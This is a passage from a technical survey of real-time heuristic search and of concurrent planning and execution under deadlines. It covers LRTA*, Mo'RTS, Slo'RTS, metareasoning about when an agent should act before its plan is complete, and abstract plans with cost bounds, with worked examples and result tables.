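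The argument requires that every action has a positive cost, the number of states is finite, and the agent can reach the goal from every state. In an infinite space, the agent could follow misleading values along a wrong path forever. If some actions cannot be undone, it may enter a region from which it cannot reach the goal. Even when the conditions hold, the proof gives no useful limit on how long the agent will take to reach the goal.

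In *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2026), Thomas and Ruml showed that the same proof does not cover LRTA*, although Korf wrote that it did. In their example, six cells a to f lie in a row with estimates 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5. An agent at d that looks two steps ahead sees b, with a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and f, with a total of 2 + 5 = 7. The stored value of d therefore stays at 3, and the agent steps to c. From there it sees the same values in mirror image, so it steps back to d and repeats the two moves forever.

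The fault appears only if the agent looks more than one step ahead and the heuristic is *inconsistent*, meaning that an estimate can drop by more than the cost of a step. Using the highest total along each path, rather than only the total at its end, fixes the fault. On the way to b the agent would pass c, whose estimate implies a cost of at least 1 + 3 = 4. The value of d therefore rises to 4, and the agent eventually escapes. An earlier family of algorithms used this rule because it gives more accurate values.

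The error mattered in practice for planners that deal with moving obstacles, whose heuristics may have to depend on time. Crossing a road, for example, might take 10 seconds when the way is clear and 45 when the agent has to wait for the light. Thomas and Ruml's 2025 paper extended the proof that the agent reaches its goal to costs that change with time. The 2026 paper examined three published planners for moving obstacles and found that two needed the repair, while the third was already guaranteed to reach the goal under the three conditions.

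The two papers also describe a choice between learning more and moving more cautiously. A planner that updates every state it has searched may head for any edge state with a lower value than its current state. One that makes the repaired update only at its current state must take the first step toward the edge state with the lowest f. Updating fewer states leaves more time for searching, which helped in some earlier tests.

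An agent can also guarantee that it reaches the goal without learning new heuristic values. Time-Bounded A* continues a single A* search from the original starting point while the agent moves toward whichever state currently looks best. When a different state starts to look best, the agent may have to retrace its steps, in the worst case all the way to the start. This is impossible where actions cannot be undone, such as when a video game character has jumped off a ledge. *Real-Time LaCAM for Real-Time MAPF* (2025) applies the idea behind Time-Bounded A* to many agents that must avoid one another. *Dynamic Agent Grouping ECBS* (2025) instead raises heuristic values for the joint positions of groups of agents that block one another's better paths.

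### Searching while moving

Researchers used to compare real-time algorithms mainly by the length of the routes they produced. By that measure nothing can beat A*, because the measure ignores how long A* keeps the agent waiting. Kiesel and colleagues instead used goal achievement time, which they calculated as

planning time + execution time − time spent doing both at once.

The last term is zero for an agent that plans first and moves afterwards. If an agent plans almost entirely while moving, its goal achievement time is close to its travel time. The formula doesn't count computation done during movement, which is reasonable if the robot has a dedicated planning processor but less so if other tasks need the same processor.

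Kiesel and colleagues used this measure to improve LSS-LRTA*, which normally moves all the way to the chosen edge state before it acts on a new search. In a game where a knight jumps between platforms, this worked worse than taking one step at a time. The agent committed to many actions after a search that lasted no longer than a single action. It did better when it used the whole duration of those actions for the next search. A longer path to the edge then allows a larger search, which may in turn allow a longer path.

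They also corrected a bias in how the agent picks an edge state. A heuristic that never overestimates usually underestimates, and the error tends to grow with the remaining distance. If two edge states have the same f, the one farther from the goal is therefore probably worse than it looks. The corrected estimate, written f̂ and read "f-hat", is

f̂ = g + h + ε·d,

where d is the estimated number of steps left and ε is the average error per step. The program measures ε during the search by checking how much f rises from a state to its best successor, since with a perfect heuristic it would not rise at all. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two edge states both have f = 30, with 25 steps left from one and 10 from the other. Their corrected values are 35 and 32, so the agent heads for the second.

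The resulting algorithm, *Dynamic f̂*, combines the correction with the longer searches. It had the best goal achievement times on the platform game, the 15-tile puzzle and a game about crossing traffic. On a map from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*, A* did best at every movement speed tested because it could find the shortest route almost at once.

Kiesel and colleagues proved that Dynamic f̂ eventually reaches the goal if the number of states is finite, the original heuristic never overestimates, and the agent cannot get trapped. In the traffic game, they met the last condition by returning the agent to the start whenever it hit an obstacle.

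### Whether to wait and how far to commit

Dynamic f̂ always moves as soon as its search time runs out, even if two options look almost equally good and a little more search would show which is better. It also always commits to the whole path to the edge of its search. Designers usually decide in advance when an agent stops searching and how much of the path it commits to. RTA*, for instance, commits to one action at a time. The robot planner in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) searches for a set period, such as three seconds. If it has not reached the goal by then, the robot carries out the first few actions of the best partial path.

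In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015) let the agent make both decisions during the search. For the first, they considered problems that include an *identity action*, which takes time but leaves the state unchanged. Standing still is an identity action for a robot in an empty corridor, but not for one in the path of a forklift. If the agent stands still, it can keep extending its current search, whereas after a move it must start a new search from the new state.

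The agent waits only if

B > t,

where t is the duration of the wait and B is the time that further search is expected to save. This is the value of computation again, measured in time to the goal. Let α be the action that currently looks best and β its rival, and let x_α and x_β be their estimated times to the goal after the extra search. If β overtakes α, the agent saves x_α − x_β, and otherwise it saves nothing. So

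B = E[max(0, x_α − x_β)].

To calculate this, the agent has to predict how far its estimates might shift. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml assume that each future estimate follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the current f̂. If the search went all the way to the goal, the standard deviation would be ε·d, the same quantity that Dynamic f̂ uses to correct its estimates. A shorter search should shift them less. If it covers d_s of the remaining d steps, the variance is

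(ε·d)² × min(1, d_s/d).

This version of the formula comes from *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017). The last factor in the 2015 paper is 1 − min(1, d_s/d), which would make the estimates shift most when the agent does not search at all. The later version fits the purpose of the calculation, but it is unclear which version produced the 2015 results.

The number of steps covered, d_s, is usually much smaller than the number of expansions, because the search keeps switching between paths. To estimate d_s, the program records how many expansions usually pass between finding a state and expanding it, and divides the number of expansions available during the wait by that number.

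Suppose the robot expects to arrive in 50 seconds through the left door and 52 through the right, with 40 steps left either way and an average error of 0.2 seconds per step. Waiting one second allows 100 expansions, and a state typically waits through ten expansions before its own turn, so the search should advance ten steps. The full standard deviation is 0.2 × 40 = 8 seconds. A quarter of the way to the goal, it is 8 × √0.25 = 4 seconds. The expected saving B is then about 1.4 seconds, which is more than the one-second wait, so the robot should wait. If the estimate for the right door were 56 seconds, B would be only about 0.4 seconds, and the robot should go left at once.

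The second decision is how many actions to commit to. The agent calculates B at each point along the path to the edge where different options lead to different edge states. It commits only to the actions before the first point where more search seems worthwhile. The drawback of stopping early is that the next search has to cover some of the same ground again and has less time to do it. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml estimate this drawback from the time needed to search the abandoned part of the path again, but they were not fully satisfied with that estimate. They named the two rules together *Mo'RTS*, for metareasoning online real-time search.

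### Why the ranking reverses

O'Ceallaigh and Ruml first tested their rules on four maps they had designed to show different behaviour. The first had nested cups, several layers of walls that trap an agent heading straight for the goal. The second had a flat wall with a narrow gap at each end. In the third, a slalom course led to the goal, but going round the outside was quicker. The fourth was much larger, with small obstacles spread evenly across it. The table gives goal achievement times in steps, with ten expansions allowed per step.

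| Method | Nested cups | Wall | Slalom | Uniform obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 166 | 102 | 177 | 29,578 |
| LSS-LRTA* | 3,500 | 523 | 382 | 3,195 |
| Dynamic f̂ | 5,322 | 717 | 638 | 2,997 |
| Waiting rule only | 970 | 101 | 161 | 2,997 |
| Mo'RTS | 241 | 140 | 161 | 2,997 |

A* was more than 20 times as fast as LSS-LRTA* in the cups but took about nine times as long on the uniform map. In the cups, A* waited 90 steps and then moved for 76. The map had only 1,479 cells and A* expands each cell at most once, so it could never have waited more than 148 steps. LSS-LRTA* hardly waited but moved about 3,500 steps, because it had to revisit the same cells repeatedly until their values had risen enough for it to leave.

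On the uniform map, an agent using A* waited 27,180 steps for a route of 2,398, because A* had to compare a great many routes of almost equal length to find the best. An agent using Mo'RTS waited one step and moved for 2,996. Its route was 25 percent longer, but each obstacle took only one step to get around, so each mistake added very little to the route. Planning first works well when a wrong move does a lot of harm and the search is small, and moving early works well in the opposite case.

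Mo'RTS came close to the better approach on all four maps. In the cups it waited 82 steps, almost as long as A*. Dynamic f̂ did worst there because the search found large errors in the heuristic, which increased ε and made the agent favour states that seemed close to the goal. Under the waiting rule, a larger ε instead favours searching longer.

Most of the improvement came from the waiting rule. Used alone, the rule for shortening commitments took 4,238 steps in the cups and 4,794 on the slalom, where it was slower than every other method tested. Adding it to the waiting rule cut the time in the cups from 970 to 241, which surprised O'Ceallaigh and Ruml.

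These figures come from one map of each kind. The tests also left out the longer searches that normally help Dynamic f̂, to make the behaviour easier to follow, so the figures understate what it can do.

The four larger benchmarks restored those longer searches and varied the computing speed from 100 to a million expansions per unit of action time.

| Benchmark | Problems | Main result |
|---|---|---|
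| *Dragon Age* map | 25 | A* was hard to beat; the waiting rule helped slightly when computing was slow |
| 15-tile puzzle | 100 | The waiting rule gave a clear advantage over Dynamic f̂ |
| Platform game | 100 | Both rules did about as well as Dynamic f̂, and better than LSS-LRTA* |
| Traffic game | 25 | The agent could not wait; shortening commitments gave the best results |

Mo'RTS roughly matched the better of its two rules on each benchmark. This is stronger evidence than the small maps, since the benchmark problems were not designed around the method. But the gains over Dynamic f̂ were large on only two of the four benchmarks, and all the problems had predictable outcomes and complete information.

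When O'Ceallaigh and Ruml checked their method's Gaussian assumption, the fit seemed "remarkably poor", and they were surprised that the algorithms did so well. One possible explanation is that the agent only needs to know whether B is larger than t, so a rough estimate is enough when the two are far apart.

An algorithm called Nancy also keeps a probability distribution for the cost of each option, and expands states to reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong action. Its first version used Gaussian distributions, which *Real-time Planning as Data-driven Decision-making* (2020) describes as not necessarily justified. In *Beliefs We Can Believe in*, Fickert, Gu and colleagues (2020) replaced these with distributions built from records of how far the heuristic had been wrong on similar problems. The new version could do well in domains where the original did poorly. However, someone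 has to collect those records first, whereas the 2015 method measures its errors during the search.

### Slowing down to think

Cserna and colleagues extended the waiting rule to cases where no action leaves the world unchanged but some actions take longer than others. For example, a driver approaching a motorway exit cannot stop to study the map but can slow down.

An agent that is still planning while it acts may benefit from taking the slower of two actions that lead to the same state, because it has more time to search before its next decision and may then choose better. Ordinary planners never choose the slower action, which is correct when planning is already complete, because arriving later can't help.

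Their algorithm, Slo'RTS, therefore evaluates an action by its duration plus the time the agent expects to need afterwards, allowing for what the agent may learn while it acts. Suppose a robot is heading for a junction where it can choose between two routes, each estimated to take 60 seconds. It can reach the junction in one second or in four. Searching on the way would change each route's estimate, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds after one second of search and 16 seconds after four.

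The robot will take whichever route looks better when it arrives. The expected value of the lower estimate is 55.5 seconds after one second of search and 51.0 after four. Adding the search time gives an expected total of 56.5 seconds for the fast approach and 55.0 for the slow one, so the robot should slow down. If the standard deviations were only 2 and 4 seconds, the totals would be 59.9 and 61.7, so the robot should hurry.

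Cserna and colleagues tested Slo'RTS on a grid that imitated a motorway with a series of exits from which the agent could not turn back. Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached the goal sooner than LSS-LRTA*, which always drove at full speed. In another test, Slo'RTS slowed down before an L-shaped obstacle and found a shorter way through smaller obstacles nearby, while LSS-LRTA* went round the outside.

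The tests on these simple maps show that the effect exists, but not how often it matters in practice. The maps contained the consequential decisions that make slowing down worthwhile, and the tests compared Slo'RTS only with LSS-LRTA*. Slo'RTS also accounts only for the decision immediately after the next action, so it may not slow down early enough for an exit that is several actions away.

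## When should an agent with a deadline act before it has a complete plan?

The agents in the previous section tried to reach their goals as soon as possible, but an agent with a deadline should maximize its chance of arriving on time. If the laboratory accepts parcels until noon, arriving at 11:45 is as good as arriving at 11:30, but 12:01 is too late. The robot also has no set time limit for each action, so it can decide when to start moving.

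### Plans that expire during the search

In situated temporal planning, the agent must complete its plan before it acts. The planner receives a timetable of outside events, such as train departures and closing times, measured from the start of planning.

Each partial plan can have its own deadline, and the planner may not know that deadline until it has worked out the last step. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2021), in *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning*, treat each partial plan as a separate search and let all the searches share one processor. For each search, the planner has a probability distribution for the computing time it still needs and another for its deadline. If sᵢ is the probability that search i produces a plan in time, the agent's chance of success is

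1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ),

because the agent fails only if every search fails.

In one published example, an agent has two searches it can run. Search A needs either two or five minutes, with equal probability, and its plan expires two minutes from the start. Search B needs two minutes with probability 3/4 and 20 minutes otherwise, and its plan expires four minutes from the start. B is more likely to succeed, but running A first still leaves time to try B, so the chance that one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. Running B first leaves no time for A, so the chance is only 0.75.

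If the planner knows all the deadlines, it can always run the searches in order of deadline without reducing its chance of success. Suppose a search with a later deadline comes just before one with an earlier deadline. Swapping them moves the more urgent search forward, and the other still ends before both deadlines. The planner then only has to choose how long to spend on each search, which takes time polynomial in the number of searches and the longest deadline.

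For unknown deadlines, Shperberg and colleagues use a greedy rule. The planner gives the next slice of time to a search with a large expected gain per minute and a large expected loss if it is delayed. An earlier rule measured urgency by the average deadline, which can be misleading. If B's plan expires after two minutes with probability 3/4 and after ten otherwise, the average is still four minutes. But the planner should now start with B, which gives a 0.75 chance of success, compared with about 0.59 if it starts with A.

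### A deadline of twelve minutes

If every plan will expire before the agent can finish searching for it, no schedule of searches can help. The agent's only chance is then to start acting while it is still planning, at the risk of taking a wrong first step.

Suppose a robot has 12 minutes to reach its goal. Carrying out the plan takes six minutes, and finding it takes four or eight, with equal probability. If the robot waits for the complete plan, it arrives at minute 10 or minute 14, so it succeeds half the time.

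The robot could instead start a two-minute first action at once. Suppose this action is right with probability p, the robot cannot undo a wrong action, and moving does not change the search time. If the action is right, four minutes of execution remain when the search ends, so the robot arrives at minute 8 or 12 and succeeds either way. If the action is wrong, the robot fails. Its chance of success is therefore p, so starting at once is better than waiting for the complete plan only if p is above 0.5.

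If the first action remains available, the robot does better to search for four minutes before deciding. Half the time, it then has a complete plan and arrives at minute 10. Otherwise, it knows that the search will take eight minutes, and it can start the first action as late as minute 6 and still finish it before the search ends. Its chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5p, which is higher than both p and 0.5 unless p is 0 or 1. The break-even value of 0.5 therefore applies only when the robot must act now or lose the chance, as with a train about to leave.

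The result also depends on the deadline, as the table shows for whole numbers of minutes.

| Deadline | Wait for the complete plan | Start at once | Start as late as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 minutes | 0 | 0.5p | 0.5p |
| 10 or 11 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5p | 0.5 |
| 12 or 13 minutes | 0.5 | p | 0.5 + 0.5p |
| 14 minutes or more | 1 | p | 1 |

With 14 minutes or more, acting early can only do harm. With 10 or 11 minutes, it does not help either, because the four-minute search leaves enough time to carry out the whole plan and the eight-minute search is too slow even with a head start. So a tighter deadline does not always make early action more attractive.

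The example treats a wrong action as fatal. If the robot could undo it in two minutes, starting at once would also succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.5p. When the search took four minutes, the robot would reverse its mistake by minute 6 and finish the full plan by minute 12.

### The formal model

*Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues, 2021) extended the model of competing searches to agents that can act before they finish planning. In its introductory example, a traveller has two plans for reaching the airport. The train plan begins with a two-minute lift ride, and the taxi plan begins with a two-minute phone call, which the traveller can't make in the lift because there is no reception. If each plan needs seven more minutes of planning and only six remain, the traveller has to choose between the lift and the phone before knowing whether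 either plan will work.

In the 2023 version of the model, each search i has three parts:

- Hᵢ, the actions already chosen for the start of the plan, such as phoning for a taxi and riding in it.
- Mᵢ(t), the probability that the search finishes within t minutes of computing.
- Dᵢ, the *induced deadline*, which is the final deadline minus the time needed for the part of the plan that the search has not yet found.

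For the traveller's 30-minute taxi journey, the induced deadline is minute 29 or minute 20, depending on how long it takes to pay the driver. The traveller learns which it is only when the search ends. To succeed, the agent must finish the search and the actions in Hᵢ by the induced deadline.

When an agent acts, it must abandon every search whose plan begins with a different action. But once it has boarded a train, the train's departure time no longer limits its search for the rest of the plan. When Elboher and colleagues shorten the traveller's deadline from 30 minutes to 25, an agent that waits for a complete plan cannot succeed, while one that takes the taxi before it finishes planning succeeds half the time.

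The model assumes that the agent knows how long each action in Hᵢ takes, that it cannot interrupt an action or do two at once, and that the uncertain times are independent. It also assumes that the agent knows the probability distributions, an assumption that later caused problems in a real planner.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Situated planning is the special case of this model in which no search has any actions ready to start. Choosing the best schedule is NP-hard even in that case, by a reduction from the knapsack problem, so it is also NP-hard in the full model. A program can in principle compute the best decision for every combination of clock time, search progress and actions taken, but in tests by Elboher and colleagues this became infeasible with more than two searches.

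The problem is simpler when the induced deadlines are known, though it is still NP-hard. The agent can then fix its whole schedule in advance, because it abandons the schedule only if a search succeeds. It can also give each search its computing time in one block. It loses nothing by being *lazy*, that is, by delaying each action until any further delay would make the plan late. The robot with 12 minutes should likewise wait until minute 6, because waiting might make the gamble unnecessary.

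The remaining difficulty is deciding when to take each action. An action can end some of the other searches, so its starting time affects how long those searches can run. If the starting times are fixed, the planner can use the method for known deadlines, but the number of combinations of starting times grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Elboher and colleagues found two cases in which the number of combinations stays manageable. In one, no search has more than a fixed number of actions ready to start. In the other, every search has the same *slack*, so the agent has to consider only the last possible starting time. Slack is the longest time the agent can delay its first action without making the plan late, which is six minutes in the 12-minute example.

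The researchers tested several approximate methods for the general case on the 15-tile puzzle. They first solved 10,000 puzzles to learn how search time and solution length depend on the heuristic's estimate. Then they created problems with 2 to 50 competing searches. Each move took one, two or three units of time, and the deadline was four times the estimated number of moves.

With short moves, most methods usually succeeded. As the moves became longer, the success rates of methods that waited for a complete plan fell, while those of methods that could act early declined less. Two of the methods that could act early were *demand-execution* and *Max-LET*. Demand-execution chooses the next computation as if the agent could not act early, and takes an action only when that computation would otherwise come too late. Max-LET schedules each search's actions at their latest possible starting times,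 plans the computation around them and picks the best result. Max-LET succeeded slightly more often, but demand-execution ran orders of magnitude faster. Of the methods with the highest success rates, only one version of Max-LET took less than a second, which the researchers regarded as the limit for use inside a planner.

An earlier short paper, Elboher, Shperberg and Shimony (2021), also titled *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution*, reported the same advantage for acting early. However, both papers tested the methods on search outcomes drawn from the same distributions the methods were given, so the agent always had the correct probabilities.

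### A planner that distrusts its own estimates

A real planner has to estimate those odds while it searches, and its early estimates can be far off. Coles and colleagues reported in their slides that using the 2023 model directly in a planner led to "terrible performance". The planner treated optimistic guesses as accurate and acted on them. A bad guess wastes a little search time in situated planning, but it could lead to an irreversible action when the planner acts before its plan is complete.

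Their 2024 paper therefore adds learning to the model, so each computation can also improve the agent's estimates of how long the searches will take. The agent should act at once only if no further computation is worth doing first. Finding the best policy exactly is again intractable. Even if the agent can learn only once and has only two chances to act early, the calculation time grows with the fourth power of the number of searches, which is too slow for a planner to repeat as it runs.

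The planner uses a simpler rule that compares its estimated probability of success if it starts an action now with the probability if it continues to search. It starts the action only if the first estimate is higher by a set margin. Coles and colleagues tried margins of 0.025, 0.1 and 0.25. With a margin of 0.1 and an estimated 55 percent chance of success from continuing to search, a 70 percent chance from acting now would be high enough, but 60 percent would not. The planner must also have expanded at least ten states that follow from the action. If an action looks promising but the planner has not explored it enough, the planner temporarily searches only plans that begin with that action.

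Coles and colleagues tested the planner on 100 problems from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition in which robots carry materials between machines in a simulated factory and each order has a deadline. Each problem had one, two or three robots. To vary the time pressure, they simulated computers that could expand between 10 and 1,000 states per second. The slower the computer, the more acting early helped. They also tested the planner on problems with an office delivery robot, but almost every method solved almost all of them.

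Further tests showed that the safeguards were necessary. At higher speeds, a planner that could act after expanding a single state did worse on the factory problems than one that never acted early. Removing the rule that focuses the search on promising but unexplored actions caused less harm. Without it, the planner still beat waiting in most cases, but waiting was better with two robots and a fast computer.

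### Values that depend on what the agent has already done

The 2024 planner still chose which states to expand by a measure designed for situated planning, which assumes that the search must finish before any action starts. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, replaced this measure. ("Dispatching" an action means starting to carry it out.) The new value of a partial plan at time t is

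Pr(t + m ≤ d),

where m is the remaining search time and d is the latest time at which the agent can start the actions it has not yet dispatched.

Suppose a plan begins with boarding a train that leaves in five minutes. The later steps can wait until minute 40, and the agent needs another 20 minutes of search to complete the plan. If it can't act until the search is done, it will miss the train, and the plan's value is zero. If it boards the train and keeps searching, it has until minute 40 to finish, and the value is one.

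The planner alternates between two ways of choosing the next state. One ignores the deadlines and favours states that seem close to the goal. The other favours states with the lowest probability of failure, assuming the agent has already taken every action leading to them. This directs the search toward actions the agent may soon have to decide on. It also helps expose what the paper calls "poisoned chalices", actions that look attractive only because the planner has barely explored what follows.

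The table shows how many problems each planner solved in total at eight computing speeds, out of 800 in each row. Each figure is for the planner's best setting.

| Robots | Wait for a complete plan | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 586 | 602 |
| 2 | 108 | 251 | 267 |
| 3 | 24 | 94 | 117 |

With one robot, acting early made little difference overall. With two or three, the search was much larger, and the planners that could act early solved more than twice as many problems. Most of that gain came with the 2024 planner, and the new values added less.

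The results differ greatly between speeds, which the totals don't show. The next table gives the number of one-robot problems, out of 100, that each planner solved at each speed with its best setting for that speed.

| States expanded per second | Wait for a complete plan | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 29 |
| 20 | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| 50 | 85 | 33 | 31 |
| 100 | 74 | 90 | 99 |
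| 200 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 50 expansions per second, the planner that waited solved 85 problems, while neither of the planners that could act early solved more than 33. The paper does not explain this result. The waiting planner also did better at 50 expansions per second than at 100, so part of the gap may come from a peculiarity of these problems. Even so, an agent that acts early whenever its computer is slow could do much worse than one that always waits.

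The 2025 planner also did worse at the slowest speed, where it solved none of the three-robot problems and its 2024 predecessor solved eight. In the one-robot tests, the two ways of choosing a state agreed about 78 percent of the time at 10 expansions per second and less than 21 percent at 1,000. The planner's designers had expected the opposite, with more agreement when the planner had more time. The two may agree more on a slow computer because almost every plan looks certain to be late, so the planner cannot rank plans by probability of failure and falls back on closeness to the goal.

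These experiments are good evidence that acting early can help on large problems with tight deadlines, but it made much difference in only one of the kinds of task tested. Every action in the experiments also worked as predicted and took a known amount of time. Coles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their method was still a long way from use on real robots, where actions can fail or take longer than expected.

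### Judging the risk of an early step

How much risk an agent should take depends on what happens if the risky choice fails. In *Situated Planning with Soft Goals*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2026) study agents that have several goals but need not achieve them all. In one example, the agent has time for only one of two searches. The safe search is certain to find a plan with a cost of 15. The risky one finds a plan with a cost of 5 half the time and otherwise finds nothing. Having no plan costs 100, so the risky search has an expected cost of 52.5 and the agent should choose the safe one. If the agent already has a plan with a cost of 20, the expected cost of the risky search falls to 12.5, so it becomes the better choice.

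The planner in that paper finishes its plan before acting, but the same reasoning applies to acting early. A robot can accept more doubt about its first step if a wrong step would still leave it a usable route. The experiments are initial evidence that the method works. It left fewer goals unachieved on five of the six problems the paper lists, although those six were chosen from problems where the methods differed.

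An agent can also make a better decision if it knows how further delay would affect the outcome. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) computes the best plan for every possible starting time in advance. In its example, a robot can deliver a meal by a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road, but a freight train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot leaves at 3:19, it arrives at 3:29. If it leaves at 3:20, it has to take the slower road and arrives at 3:40, so leaving one minute later makes it arrive 11 minutes later. But if it leaves at any time between 3:30 and 3:40, it arrives at 3:50, because it can wait for the train to pass and then take the faster road. It could therefore use those ten minutes to think without arriving any later.

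The full set of plans grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. But the method needs a complete timetable of future events and enough time to compute the plans beforehand, so it cannot help an agent that is already short of planning time.

An agent can take some actions early with little risk because the unfinished part of the plan does not affect them. [*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*] uses this approach for a robot that gets its corrections from a large AI model.

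In this 2026 system, the robot continues with the actions that a pending correction cannot affect and waits if it runs out of them. If one of those actions fails in the meantime, the robot discards the correction and plans again from the new situation.

Other planners can underestimate the harm of an irreversible step because of how they measure distance. Many estimate a state's distance to the goal with a measure that is the same in both directions. By that measure, a robot that has dropped off a ledge is still close to the top, even if it can never climb back. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that such a measure limits the penalty for an irreversible outcome to three times the length of the plan under consideration, however long the task is. The planner may then choose a short route that could trap it over a longer, safe one. With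 a measure that accounts for direction, the penalty for getting trapped is the loss of the whole task.

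## How good must an abstract plan be before an agent acts on it?

An agent that is short of time can make an *abstract plan*, which consists of large steps whose details it has not yet worked out, such as "cross the yard, then take the parcel up to the laboratory". *Refinement* replaces one of these steps with more detailed ones, and is repeated until the agent can do every step directly. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a doctorate, which may take millions of actions such as reading a word or striking a key. Nobody could plan all of these in advance, but a student can make a rough plan for the whole degree and a detailed one for the first week.

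The parcel robot can also start before it has refined every step. It needs an exact path across the yard before it leaves the dock, but it can work out how to open the laboratory door on the way. Refining the later steps early may waste time, because their details often depend on where the first step ends. If the robot doesn't know which lift will be free, it gains little by planning a path from each one.

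The robot may cross the yard and then find that the rest of the plan is impossible or much slower than expected.

### What makes an abstract plan good

The quality of an abstract plan can mean any of these:

- **Refinability:** whether the agent can fill in the details at all.
- **Cost:** how long the plan takes if the agent fills in the details in the best way.
- **Precision:** how closely the agent can estimate that cost in advance.

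A plan can be good in one respect and bad in another. Driving through an old tunnel might take only six minutes, but the tunnel may be closed. The perimeter road is certain to be open and its driving time is easy to predict, but it is slow.

An agent that refines an abstract plan learns more about whether the plan's best version exists and how good it is, and may then switch to another plan. Refinement does not improve that best version, whereas in the performance profiles described earlier, the planner keeps finding better complete plans.

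### When the details always work out

An abstraction has the *downward refinement property* if the agent can refine every abstract plan that reaches the goal into a detailed plan that also reaches it. A planner with such an abstraction never has to discard an abstract solution because no detailed version of it works.

Many useful abstractions lack this property. A map that shows only yards and buildings may include a route through a doorway too narrow for the robot. If a plan has six abstract steps and the agent has an independent 95 percent chance of being able to refine each one, the chance that it can refine all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. If the robot has already carried out four steps when the fifth turns out to be impossible, it has to drive back, which it may be unable to do.

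Even the downward refinement property is not enough for an agent that refines one step at a time. Suppose the laboratory building has a wide north door and a south door that is too narrow for the robot. The robot can refine "cross the yard, then enter the building" by going to the north door. But if it crosses the yard by rolling down a one-way ramp to the south door, it is stuck, although the abstract plan was sound. The agent needs a stronger guarantee that it can complete the later steps however it carries out the first. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*, call steps with this property *serializable*.

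*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) uses logic to define sound and complete abstractions. With a *sound* abstraction, an agent can refine the steps of a high-level plan one by one without having to go back, which protects it from starting on a plan that will fail. If the abstraction is *complete*, the abstract description implies that a sequence of abstract actions works whenever some refinement of it is certain to work, so the agent doesn't overlook a plan that would succeed.

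### Upper and lower bounds on cost

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe developed a way to reason about an abstract plan's cost as well as whether it can be refined. They treat an abstract step as the set of all detailed plans that would carry it out. They called the approach *angelic semantics* because the agent itself will later choose from this set and can count on a favourable choice, whereas it would have to prepare for the worst if an opponent chose.

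Finding the cheapest plan in the set can be as hard as the original planning problem. The planner instead uses a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with

L ≤ cost of the best refinement ≤ U.

Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, adapt these lower and upper bounds on a step's cost, L and U, to robot motion planning. If U is finite, the agent can refine the step from every starting state the bound covers, and if L is infinite, no refinement exists. The smaller the gap between L and U, the more precisely the agent knows the cost.

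The bounds come from knowledge of the environment. Vega-Brown and Roy divide a map into overlapping regions, and each abstract step takes the robot through one region into the next. The straight-line distance between two points is a lower bound on the length of any path between them. If the obstacles in a region never lengthen a path by more than 20 percent, then 1.2 times that distance is an upper bound. If an obstacle might cut the region in two, there is no finite upper bound.

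Suppose the parcel robot has three abstract plans with these invented bounds:

| Abstract plan | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the main building | 8 min | 14 min |
| Take the perimeter road | 15 min | 16 min |
| Go through the old tunnel | 6 min | none |

The robot can discard the perimeter road without refining it, because that route takes at least 15 minutes and at least one route through the main building takes 14 or less. The tunnel could be the fastest route, but the robot does not know whether it is open.

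If the laboratory closes in 15 minutes, the robot can commit to the main building before choosing a single turn, as long as it can work out the turns while driving. This plan takes at most 14 minutes and no plan takes less than six, so further search can save at most eight minutes. The robot can use that figure in its stopping rule as an upper limit on the benefit of searching. With a deadline of ten minutes, the robot has no guarantee of arriving on time. It must either refine the plan until the upper bound falls to ten minutes or risk missing the deadline.

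The guarantee must also still hold after the robot's first move. Suppose crossing the yard takes at most four minutes and the rest of the journey at most ten. The total bound of 14 minutes is valid only if the ten-minute bound holds wherever the crossing may end. If it holds only from the north door, the robot has to refine "cross the yard" in a way that ends there to keep the guarantee.

Vega-Brown and Roy call an abstraction *admissible* if its bounds are correct and refinement never loses a detailed plan. They proved that a search with such an abstraction finds the best detailed plan if a plan exists and every step has a lower bound above zero. Earlier results guaranteed only the best plan that the hierarchy could express.

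The table compares several planners on a navigation problem with 10,000 sampled positions. It shows planning time and route cost relative to A*, which found an optimal route.

| Planner | Planning time | Route cost |
|---|---|---|
| A*, without abstraction | 1 | 1 |
| Original angelic planner | 3.8 | 1 |
| Vega-Brown and Roy's planner | 0.10 | 1 |
| The same planner, with routes up to 2.5 times the optimal cost allowed | 0.017 | 1.06 |

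The original angelic planner took longer than A* because some of its lower bounds were too weak. Where regions touch, the lower bound for moving between them can be zero, so the planner spent most of its time on plans that went back and forth between regions. Vega-Brown and Roy's planner postpones such plans. It solved puzzles with up to 32 locked doors, finding routes of at most twice the optimal cost. Search without abstraction became infeasible with only a few doors.

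The comparison used a single navigation problem, and the planners completed their plans before any robot moved. The results show that good bounds can greatly speed up planning and that weak ones can slow it down. They don't measure how much an agent gains by starting to move based on its bounds.

### Planning in the now

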